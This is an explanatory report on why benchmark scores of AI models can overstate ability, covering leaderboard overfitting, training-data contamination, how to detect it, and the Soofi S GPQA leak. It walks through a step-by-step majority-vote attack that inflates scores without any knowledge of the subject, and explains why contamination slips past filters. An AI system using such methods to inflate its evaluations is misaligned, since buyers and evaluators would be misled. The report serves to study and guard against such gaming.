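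The guarantee therefore depends on whether the developer finished the model before the questions were published, not on what the questions contain. If a benchmark's builders drew its 1,000 questions at random, the bound holds for a model finished before publication. It does not hold for a model finished the following year, even if the test is run in the same way, because that model's developer could have prepared for those questions. A statistical margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for such preparation.

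### Choosing among many models

A developer who never sees the questions can still fit a model to them using the scores. How much this matters depends on whether the developer chooses submissions before or after seeing earlier results.

Take the harmless case first. A developer has *k* models, all finished before any of them is scored, and runs every one on the same *n* questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound, which adds up the risk of error over all the models. The chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most

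2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

At 95% confidence and with 1,000 questions, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. The 3.9 points above covered errors in one direction only. The margin grows very slowly, with the square root of log *k*. A tester who knows how many models the developer tried can allow for it.

The bound requires that none of the models depends on the test set. This is no longer true if the developer sees the first model's score before building the second, because the score reveals a little about the answer key, and the second model may incorporate that information. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows how this affects the number of test questions needed to score the models accurately. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of models if the developer fixes them all in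 advance, but it can grow in proportion to the number of models if the developer chooses them in light of earlier scores and the tester reports plain averages.

### The boosting attack, step by step

Blum and Hardt show how to exploit the scores with an attack that uses no knowledge of the subject at all. Their setting is Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors there submit answers to a long list of questions and see their score on a hidden part of it, while the other part decides the final ranking. In Blum and Hardt's simulation there are 12,000 yes/no questions, of which 4,000 count towards the public score. With 1,000 submissions, the attack goes like this:

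1. The attacker fills in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
2. The attacker submits them all and notes the public scores. A sheet gets 2,000 of the 4,000 public questions right on average, give or take about 32.
3. The attacker throws away every sheet that scored below 50%. About 500 remain, and they average about 2,025 right answers.
4. The attacker makes a final sheet by majority vote of the remaining ones, question by question.

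Each surviving sheet has only 25 extra right answers across the 4,000 public questions, but a majority vote of the 500 sheets turns this small advantage into a larger one. On each public question, an average of about 253 sheets have the right answer, and chance moves that count by about 11 either way. The right answer therefore wins the vote about 61% of the time, so the final sheet scores about 61% on the public questions. The scores contained no information about the other 8,000 questions, so the final sheet gets about 50% of those right.

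The next table gives the expected public score for different numbers of submissions. The second column is the score the attacker would get by keeping the best random sheet and skipping the vote.

| Submissions | Best single random sheet | Majority vote | Majority vote on the other 8,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

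As submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, picking the best sheet gains only one more point, in line with the logarithmic growth of the previous bound, while the vote gains almost 28. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's advantage grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the false gain until the score nears the ceiling.

Slightly rounding the reported scores doesn't prevent this gain, because the proof still holds if each score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 1.6 points here. Kaggle's rounding at the time was much finer, to five decimal places. Limiting the number of submissions helps, since the gain depends on *k*.

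A single round of feedback is enough for the attack to break the guarantee. The attacker can prepare all 1,000 random sheets beforehand, and only the last submission depends on any score.

With exact scores and enough submissions, an attacker can recover the entire answer key. Changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls reveals 4,000 answers in about 4,000 submissions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reviews mathematical results showing that more efficient schemes need only on the order of *n*/log *n* submissions for *n* answers. The slides *(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* apply the majority vote to product testing and suggest that the research could help people who test automatic threat recognition algorithms.

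### The same error without an attacker

Someone who submits 1,000 coin-toss answer sheets is plainly trying to game the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for an analyst who follows what looks like careful practice.

In one simulation, each of 20,000 records had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the label better than 50% of the time. Half the records were for training and half formed a holdout set, a test set that the analyst keeps aside. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training half and, as a precaution, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout half. A classifier built from the 500 strongest was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

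The error came from the precaution of checking variables against the holdout set. Some variables passed because they matched that set by luck, which then inflated the accuracy measured on the same set. An AI developer does much the same thing, perhaps in good faith, by trying 500 small changes to a model, keeping those that raise the benchmark score and then reporting the combined model's score.

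The standard remedy is to collect new data for every decision that depends on earlier results, which Dwork and colleagues call "usually costly and often impractical". Twenty rounds of testing with 1,000 questions each would take 20,000 questions. They propose instead that the tester add carefully chosen random noise to each reported score, so that the number of questions needed for *m* adaptive queries grows roughly with √*m* instead of *m*. A slower algorithm needs even fewer questions, but it takes too long to run on complicated data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptive queries from *n* data points.

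In the experiment with random labels, a tool of this kind removed the false 63%. The analyst learned only whether the training and holdout results roughly agreed, and got a noisy figure when they did not. In a second experiment, in which 20 of the variables did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, Dwork and colleagues had to set the tool's tolerances tighter than their proof allows, so the experiment shows that the idea works in an example but gives a buyer no guarantee to write into a contract.

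### How far this applies to tests of language models

Yes/no questions are the easiest for an attacker to exploit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove that with *m* possible answers to each question, an attacker who starts with no knowledge needs at least about *m* times as many submissions for the same gain, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with the number of questions. They also tried their attacks on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories, starting from a model with about 75% accuracy. The best attack raised the model's score by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. It considered only the model's two most likely categories for each image, which made each question similar to a yes/no question.

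Three points after 5,000 submissions may be reassuring for a ranking with wide gaps, but less so for an acceptance rule with a sharp pass mark and a smaller test. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 87% and gets 870 of 1,000 hidden questions right. On 200 of them, it narrows the choice to two answers, one of which is correct, and picks the correct one half the time. The developer can submit versions that each choose between the two answers by an arbitrary rule based on the question's wording, then build a final version that takes a majority vote among the rules that scored well. About 100 scored versions are enough, on average, to raise the score to 900, and the developer never has to see a question. The model now passes at 90%, but its accuracy on new questions is still 87%.

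Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out attacks like theirs by accident, because they take some sophistication. That is fair for the ImageNet attack, but the experiment with 10,000 random variables shows that a well-meaning analyst can arrive at a cruder version by ordinary methods. All these results describe what can happen in bad cases. The measured effect on real test sets has usually been much smaller, as Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Testers can also limit the damage through their rules for retests. For instance, Blum and Hardt's Ladder reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best.

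The theory therefore shows that the usual margin of error is no longer guaranteed after many rounds of feedback, but it doesn't predict how inflated a given score is. A buyer who still uses that margin is relying on evidence about how developers behave.

### What fixed tests are good for

One reason to use a fixed list is that two parties can run it and expect nearly the same result. Two fresh samples of 1,000 questions will give different scores for the same model, and for a model with a true rate of 90%, the gap exceeds 2.6 points about one time in twenty. A vendor whose model fails by one point on a fresh sample will ask for another sample. With a fixed list, the vendor can check the answers one by one and object to particular items.

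Shared questions also make comparisons much more precise. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 92%, each on its own 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck. Now suppose both models take the same 1,000 questions and differ on 40 of them, with the better model right on 30 and the other right on 10. The gap is still two points, but the standard error is now about 0.6, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Blum and Hardt found that leading competitors tend to fail on the same items, so they use a paired test.

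This advantage comes from giving every model the same questions, though, and those questions don't have to be old. A buyer can draw 1,000 fresh questions and give them to every bidder on the same day. The buyer needs a fixed set only to compare this year's model directly with last year's figures.

A fixed test set also saves work, because the questions have to be written, answered and checked for sense only once. In specialised fields, this work requires experts. A fixed set is also easier to name in a contract. A fresh-sample clause has to specify who draws the questions, from which pool, how many, who grades them and what happens if a question is faulty, and the parties could later dispute any of these terms.

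Sometimes the buyer only needs the model to handle the cases on the list. A hospital may have 200 dangerous drug combinations that a prescribing assistant must flag without exception. An assistant that passes because somebody stored all 200 in a table still meets that requirement. Software companies similarly keep tests for old bugs and rerun them before each release. Passing a fixed test set is misleading only when people treat the set as a sample of something larger.

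Fixed benchmarks have also served research well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* says that they now coordinate whole research programmes around shared problems, and that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024, for which it names John Jumper. Jumper worked on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In the contest that made AlphaFold's name, entrants predict protein structures that nobody has yet published, so in this respect it resembles a fresh sample more than a fixed test set. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. But researchers mostly need the ranking of models to be right, while a buyer who requires 90% accuracy needs the score itself to be right.

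### A sample of what?

The fresh-sample rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it requires a target distribution, and nobody has agreed on one. An insurer can draw a sample from its claims, but a random sample of "general assistance" or "reasoning" could be defined in several ways. It could consist of the requests people now send to chatbots, all weighted equally. It could give more weight to requests where mistakes do more harm, or include tasks that people would hand over only if the model were better. The same model could pass at 90% under one definition and fail under another.

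Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, accept that benchmarks are useful but object to presenting them as measures of general ability. They argue that no benchmark can represent general ability, because every benchmark is specific, finite and tied to a context. Drawing fresh questions would not answer their objection, because a random sample from a pool of exam questions represents only that pool.

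Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment change in ways that no fixed distribution captures, so no sample of human-like work can be adequate. This argument has some force for open-ended use, but much less for a buyer with a defined task. The insurer needs only a sample of its own claims, and if those change, it can draw another 1,000 next quarter and test the model again.

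*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends defining what a test is meant to measure and then building a representative dataset for the task. A public authority choosing a general-purpose model would therefore publish a list of intended uses with a weight for each, and draw fresh tasks from records of those uses. Competitors would dispute the weights, as they did in South Korea, but a score of 90% would at least refer to a defined set of uses. The authority would need a new sample if it later used the model for something outside the list.

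## How do test questions get into training data, and how much do they raise scores?

Contamination can be deliberate or accidental. In controlled experiments, it has raised scores by anywhere from almost nothing, when the model later trained on plenty of clean text, to more than 25 points, when researchers trained the model heavily on the test questions at the end of training.

### Routes into the training data

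Most training text comes from the web, where copies of test questions are common. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of the training data for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all of that data. The search found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the data for OLMo 2, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. One source was an exam-practice website with a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, including answers and explanations. The 24% figure is rough because the search counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as leaks and missed copies with different formatting.

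How much of a test leaks also depends on the collection of text. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public tracker, lists contamination figures from 1.5% to 40.1% for SQuAD, a reading test.

Filtering web pages for quality can increase the share of leaked test questions in training data. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions with their solutions among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked all the documents with four automatic quality filters. The filter that OLMo 2's developers used put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K (a benchmark of school arithmetic problems) in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would keep all of these questions and increase their share of the data twentyfold. The filter's makers had trained it to recognise clear answers and explanations, and exam questions with worked solutions resemble such text.

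Programming problems often leak with their solutions because public code repositories and contest forums contain both. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's training data, reports close equivalents for 78% of the problems in a test set from the contest site Codeforces and exact duplicates for half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data as one reason for dropping that benchmark.

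Developers also train on text that other models have written. If they ask a strong model for 10,000 exercises similar to some examples, and the examples include test questions, many of the exercises will be close variants of the test. A strong model that has memorised the test may also reproduce parts of it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists such synthetic material among the sources of contamination, along with paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions. All of it can stay in the data after a developer has deleted every copy of the original questions. Models with web access can also find answers during the test, a separate problem that *Search-time Contamination* examines.

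### Why filters miss reworded questions

Developers usually look for leaks by cutting each test question into overlapping runs of words, often 13 words long, and deleting any training document that shares a run with it. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases. Take these two questions:

- A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 180 km at 60 km/h. When does it arrive?
- Travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, a train sets out at nine in the morning for a town 180 kilometres away. What time does it get there?

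The test question and its reworded copy share no run of more than two words. A filter that removed any text sharing a two-word run with the question would catch the copy, but it would also delete most of the English-language web. It would still miss a German translation, which shares no runs with the original.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on reworded MMLU questions that a standard filter would let through. The model's score rose from about 55% to about 86%, level with GPT-4, the best model at the time. They proposed a better filter, which searches the training data for the passages closest in meaning to each test question and then uses a strong language model to judge whether each pair is the same question. This takes far more computation than matching words, and it still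 fails if the search misses the right passage.

Training on paraphrased test questions is also hard to distinguish from legitimate practice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* uses "shallow generalization" for a gain that is specific to one benchmark and comes from training on material typical of it. A model trained on thousands of logic puzzles in the same format may solve a new one that doesn't paraphrase any of them, yet be no better at other kinds of reasoning.

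Benchmark publishers sometimes put a canary string, a long random code, in every file. An honest developer can remove any document containing the code from the training data, and an outsider can later ask the model to complete the code. A model that does so has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, because the code is too long and random to guess. That document may not have included the questions, since people also quote the code when they discuss the benchmark. The method fails when somebody copies a question without the code, as the owner of an exam-practice website probably would. It also fails when a dishonest developer deletes the code and keeps the questions.

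### GPQA Diamond in an open German model

A case from July 2026 shows how an ordinary mistake can put test questions into training data. Soofi S is a German-English model from a publicly funded German consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the model's training data included QA-base, a small dataset of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks in both languages. The consortium meant to use only the benchmarks' training questions. Many developers train on such questions to teach models the format of a test, and Droste and colleagues point to similar material in the data for Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

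GPQA is a benchmark of very hard science questions, all meant for testing, but they carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it took the test questions, including the 198 in the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. As a result, QA-base included reworded versions in English and machine-translated German.

People outside the consortium found the GPQA questions in the published data soon after the release. By then Soofi S had received credit for beating Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). By 24 July the consortium had confirmed the mistake in a new version of its report, withdrawn its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison. It also found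 that three other benchmarks had entered the data the same way, though it had not reported scores on any of them.

Nobody knows how much of the GPQA score came from the leak. During the stage of training that included QA-base, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers. Scores also rose by 18.3 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The developers noticed nothing unusual because the GPQA score climbed gradually. To separate learning from leakage, someone would have to repeat that stage without the GPQA questions.

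The affected material's share of the training data is a poor guide to its effect. The consortium argued correctly that this share was tiny. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for that stage, but that was still some 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to hold the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond many times over.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, took the incident as evidence that openness works, because outsiders could find the problem only because the data was published. This is the consortium's best point. The consortium also cited a test by Ellamind, a partner company, that confirmed the model's results on questions Ellamind had withheld from training, though a test by an outside evaluator would have been more convincing.

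The consortium now checks each benchmark against a list of what its publishers intended for training, which should prevent the same mistake. It also screens its final training data for runs of words shared with benchmarks. That screening would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions, because they had been paraphrased or translated.

### What detection methods can prove

Buyers can rarely search a model's training data, as Soofi's critics could. In October 2024, only 9 of 30 models had a published account of the overlap between their training and test data, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024).

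Finding test questions in a model's training data does not show that they raised its score. Godey and colleagues compared scores on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's data with scores on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they had found. One of their own models, trained on a different mix of data, had the same gap, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 8.4 points. Either these models had all seen the questions somewhere, or questions that are widely copied online tend to be easier. Godey and colleagues warn that the gap may have causes other than memorization.

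When the data is secret, testers have to work with the model itself. One clever test, from Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, uses the order of the questions. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. The test goes like this:

1. The tester joins all the questions in their published order and calculates how probable the model finds the whole text.
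2. The tester shuffles the questions and calculates the probability again, say for 99 different shuffles.
3. If the published order comes out as the most probable of the 100, the tester has evidence of contamination. For a model that has never seen the file, this would happen one time in a hundred.

This is one of the few methods with a known rate of false alarms. However, it requires the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and it works only if the model trained on the questions in their published order. It misses shuffled copies, paraphrases and single questions scattered over the web. A positive result also doesn't show how many points the leak added to the score.

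Likelihood-based tests check questions one at a time. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text, so the tester measures the probability it assigns to each word of a question. Some versions use only the least probable words, because unfamiliar text almost always contains a few words with very low probability. The tester then compares the result with results for similar text that the model cannot have seen. Such text is hard to find, because newer questions may use different words from older ones. An easy, conventionally worded question also gets a high probability, even if the model was not trained on it. The result can therefore suggest contamination, but the rate of false alarms is not firmly known.

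Another test is to prompt the model with the start of a question and check how it continues. If it reproduces a long, unpredictable ending word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, the tester learns little, because a model can memorize an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

Song and colleagues propose an audit that works through an ordinary chat interface. In the normal condition, one copy of a model passes on a question as fully as it can and another copy answers it. In the noisy condition, several copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and another copy answers from the combined result. Song and colleagues tested 100 multiple-choice questions and found that several models did better in the noisy condition. They take this as a sign that scattered clues led the models to recall memorized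 test questions. A simpler explanation is that the noisy condition can use several rewritings, and several attempts at understanding a question may also help a model that was not trained on the test. Song and colleagues allow for some such benefit but assume it is small.

Later training can also hide the evidence that a model trained on test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that trained on test questions and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for good answers. The reinforcement learning weakened every detection method in the study. A negative result from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model meets a contract's ban on training on test questions.

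### New questions of the same kind

Testers can also write new questions that match the old ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The team matched them to GSM8K on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve.

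Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites this result as evidence of contamination. The Phi and Mistral families had the most consistent gaps, while the leading models of the time had little or none. Even the models with large gaps solved many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing some answers.

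GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For a model that solves about 60% of them, the gap between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 2 points. Luck can explain a gap of 2 or 3 points, but hardly one of 8. The new problems might also be slightly harder despite the matching. Comparing gaps across models helps check this. If most models drop one point and one model drops eight, extra difficulty probably accounts for only about one point of the eight-point drop.

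For recent models, the available comparisons are less well matched. Soofi S scores higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval (73.8% to 72.2%) but lower on LBPP, a coding benchmark designed to avoid contamination (31.0% to 38.1%). This is a reason not to rely on HumanEval to choose between them, but it doesn't show that Soofi S trained on HumanEval, because the lead there is fewer than three of 164 problems and LBPP is a harder test with different problems.

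Sharma and Chopra gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, no model solved more than 11.2%. The models' skill in Python did not carry over to languages they had rarely seen. The drop is not evidence that they had memorised the Python solutions, because an experienced Python programmer would also struggle with Brainfuck, which its inventor made hard on purpose.

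Testers also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the date its training data ends. Many researchers take a lower score on the later questions as a sign of contamination. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) question whether this inference is reliable. One problem is that the later questions may be harder.

### Experiments that insert test questions on purpose

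The clearest evidence of how much contamination raises scores comes from researchers who deliberately contaminate a model and compare it with a clean one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports such an experiment with questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks. Scores rose more when the model saw the questions more often. The researchers added some questions early in training to test whether the model would forget them. For questions it had seen 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after further training on five "Chinchillas" of text, each roughly 20 tokens per model parameter.

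In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. Scores again rose with the number of copies, so the effect is not limited to multiple-choice tests. But their largest model had 344 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models companies sell.

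The effect of contamination on scores can fade with further training and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), the gap between contaminated and clean models almost vanished after both were trained further on fresh text. The gap returned during post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, with contamination raising scores by up to 4 points. A developer who checks for contamination only before post-training could therefore miss it.

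The same study compared two kinds of post-training. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, larger models gained more from the leak, and the gain did not carry over to clean benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did better on clean benchmarks. Worked mathematics problems can teach mathematics even if they come from a test, so part of a gain from contamination may reflect real improvement. The score still exaggerates ability to the extent that the model improves more on the leaked test than elsewhere.

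Contamination late in training has a stronger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on different data. One version's 13,735 fine-tuning examples included three copies of six complete test sets.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
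|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7% | 34.0% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the tests | 40.0% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0% | 37.5% | 92.5% | 61.2% |

Training on three copies of the test questions raised the average score by 10.8 points, but recall was far from perfect. The contaminated model still failed 60% of the AIME problems, all of which it had trained on. Training on 1.2 million examples without test questions produced a better model overall but took almost 90 times as many examples. The contaminated model still scored 7 points higher on Minerva Math, so a buyer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the model that was worse overall.

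Godey and colleagues went much further with a model they named Garlic. They continued training on a mix of ordinary text and test questions. The 24-billion-parameter version's score on MMLU rose from 52.2% to 79.8%. By the formula given earlier, it scored as if it had memorised 58% of the test. Its average over English and French benchmarks rose from 65.9% to 81.1%, close to the 82.3% scored by Google's Gemma 3 27B.

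For the 8-billion-parameter version of Garlic to match Qwen 2 7B, test questions had to make up 16% of the final training mix. At the higher levels of contamination, the model trained on the test questions several hundred times. Above 75%, it learned the exact wording so rigidly that its scores collapsed when the format of a question changed slightly. Accidental leaks are normally far smaller, so Garlic is better evidence of how much deliberate cheating could raise scores than of how much web crawling does.

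Garlic also shows that a check on a different benchmark can miss contamination. Godey and colleagues tried the smaller version on four benchmarks whose questions were not among those leaked. Its score on CareQA, a healthcare exam, rose from 39% to as much as 56%, while its scores on the other three changed by less than four points. MMLU includes several medical subjects, so the model may have learned some medicine from the leaked questions. A buyer who used CareQA to confirm the MMLU score would have found nothing suspicious.

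### Random rewards and leaked mathematics problems

A 2025 dispute over reinforcement learning showed how hard it can be to tell whether a score rose because test questions had leaked or because the model had improved. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues attributed it partly to the model's habit of reasoning in computer code, which became more frequent during training.

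Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems that appeared after the model's release, its rate was zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance.

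The completion test leaves little doubt that the model was trained on much of MATH-500. That alone doesn't prove that the 21.4 points came from memory, because the model could have memorised the problems and also benefited from reasoning in code. The experiment with new problems is stronger evidence, since reasoning in code should have helped there too if it were generally useful, although long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics. Either way, a gain on MATH-500 by this model is weak evidence that a training method works. Researchers who want to claim an improvement need to show it on new problems, and preferably on a model from another family.

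### Do developers gain by leaving contamination in place?

Developers could do more to remove test questions from their data, but Godey and colleagues doubt that they have good reason to. Their own team considered it and decided against it, because it would have to compare its models with others whose developers might not have cleaned their data. They describe the incentive as a game in which each developer chooses a level of contamination *c* between 0 and 1 and receives

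*u* = *m*(*c* − *c̄*) − *αc* − *βp*(*c*) − *γ*

Here *c̄* is the average of *c* among the other developers, and *m* is the value of scoring higher than they do. The model's general quality falls by *αc*. The developer gets caught with probability *p*(*c*) and then incurs a penalty *β*. The fixed cost *γ* applies only if *c* is above zero.

The other developers' choices don't change which choice is best for a developer, because *c̄* lowers the value of every option equally. If *m* is no larger than *α*, nobody contaminates. If it is larger, the best level *c\** can be above zero. At that level, the benefit of slightly more contamination equals the increase in the expected penalty, so *βp*′(*c\**) = *m* − *α*. Everyone chooses this level if the net gain covers the fixed cost.

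For example, let *m* be 10, *α* 4, *β* 15 and *γ* 0.3, and let the probability of getting caught be *c*². The best level is then 0.2, and a developer who chooses it does 0.3 better than one who stays clean, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, nobody has an advantage and each developer ends up at −1.7, compared with 0 if all had stayed clean. They would therefore all benefit from a rule that bound everyone, even though no developer benefits from cleaning up alone.

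The Garlic experiment supports the assumption that contamination does little damage to quality. When a language model graded stories by the contaminated models, ratings for coherence, style and originality fell by only about half a point each. The experiment fits less well with the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with contamination, as Godey and colleagues acknowledge, because the gains shrank as they added more test data. This reduces the incentive to add a lot of test data but leaves most of the incentive to add a little.

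The fixed cost makes sense for a developer who has to collect test questions on purpose. When contamination is accidental, the crawled text already contains test questions, and removing them takes money and effort. A developer might therefore leave them in even if they brought no net advantage, which makes the problem worse than the formula implies.

The weakest assumption is that every developer faces the same risk of getting caught. Outsiders caught the Soofi consortium within days because it had published its data. If a company with secret data had made the same mistake, outsiders could have examined only the model's behaviour, and even the consortium had seen nothing odd in its own model's behaviour. The penalty therefore falls mainly on open developers, and raising it could encourage others to keep their data secret. A buyer can avoid this problem by reducing *m* instead, for example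 by making a contract depend on fresh questions.

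## Does a test set lose its value when nobody trains on its questions?

When a group at the University of California, Berkeley, checked the scores of image-recognition models, they found that the scores were fragile, but overfitting was probably not the main cause. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning these models against the same public test sets. The theory of adaptive overfitting gave good reason to expect that this would inflate scores, even if nobody had trained on the test images.

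### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten categories. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same years, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to pick out the pictures that showed the right object. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team labelled the images, as students had for the original set.

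Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. When the team counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right, the same model's accuracy fell by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

A fall like this has three possible sources:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old images + difference in difficulty + luck of the draw

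Luck can explain only about one point with 10,000 images. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models with each other. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so overfitting should have made them fall furthest. They fell slightly less. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line (in percent):

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7 points.

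Harder images would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, both on the same bell-curve scale. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier loses accuracy and the order stays the same. If we set that amount to match the best classifier's fall from 82.9% to 72.2%, the model predicts that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, would fall from 56.5% to about 42%. It actually fell to 44%. For ResNet-152, which is in the middle of the table, the prediction is 66% and the result was 67%.

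The team also showed that a test set's difficulty can easily change. They built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, varying only how many workers had to agree that a picture showed the object.

| How the team chose images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
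| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A choice that few readers of a benchmark paper would notice moved accuracy by 14 points, but it does not fully explain the original drop in accuracy. Workers picked the images in the matched set about as often as the old ones (73% against 71%), yet models were still much less accurate on them. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. They would have needed old and new images from a single random draw to rule it out.

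### A hundred and twenty contests

Kaggle's competitions come close to this, because the company usually splits the test data at random into a public part and a private part that it uses for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

In most of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data properly at random. The other four had very little test data, such as a public set of 90 items or brain recordings from only seven people.

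The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions, and even the top tenth of them showed little sign of overfitting. In another competition, on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. A stricter statistical check found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. So some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change which entries were good.

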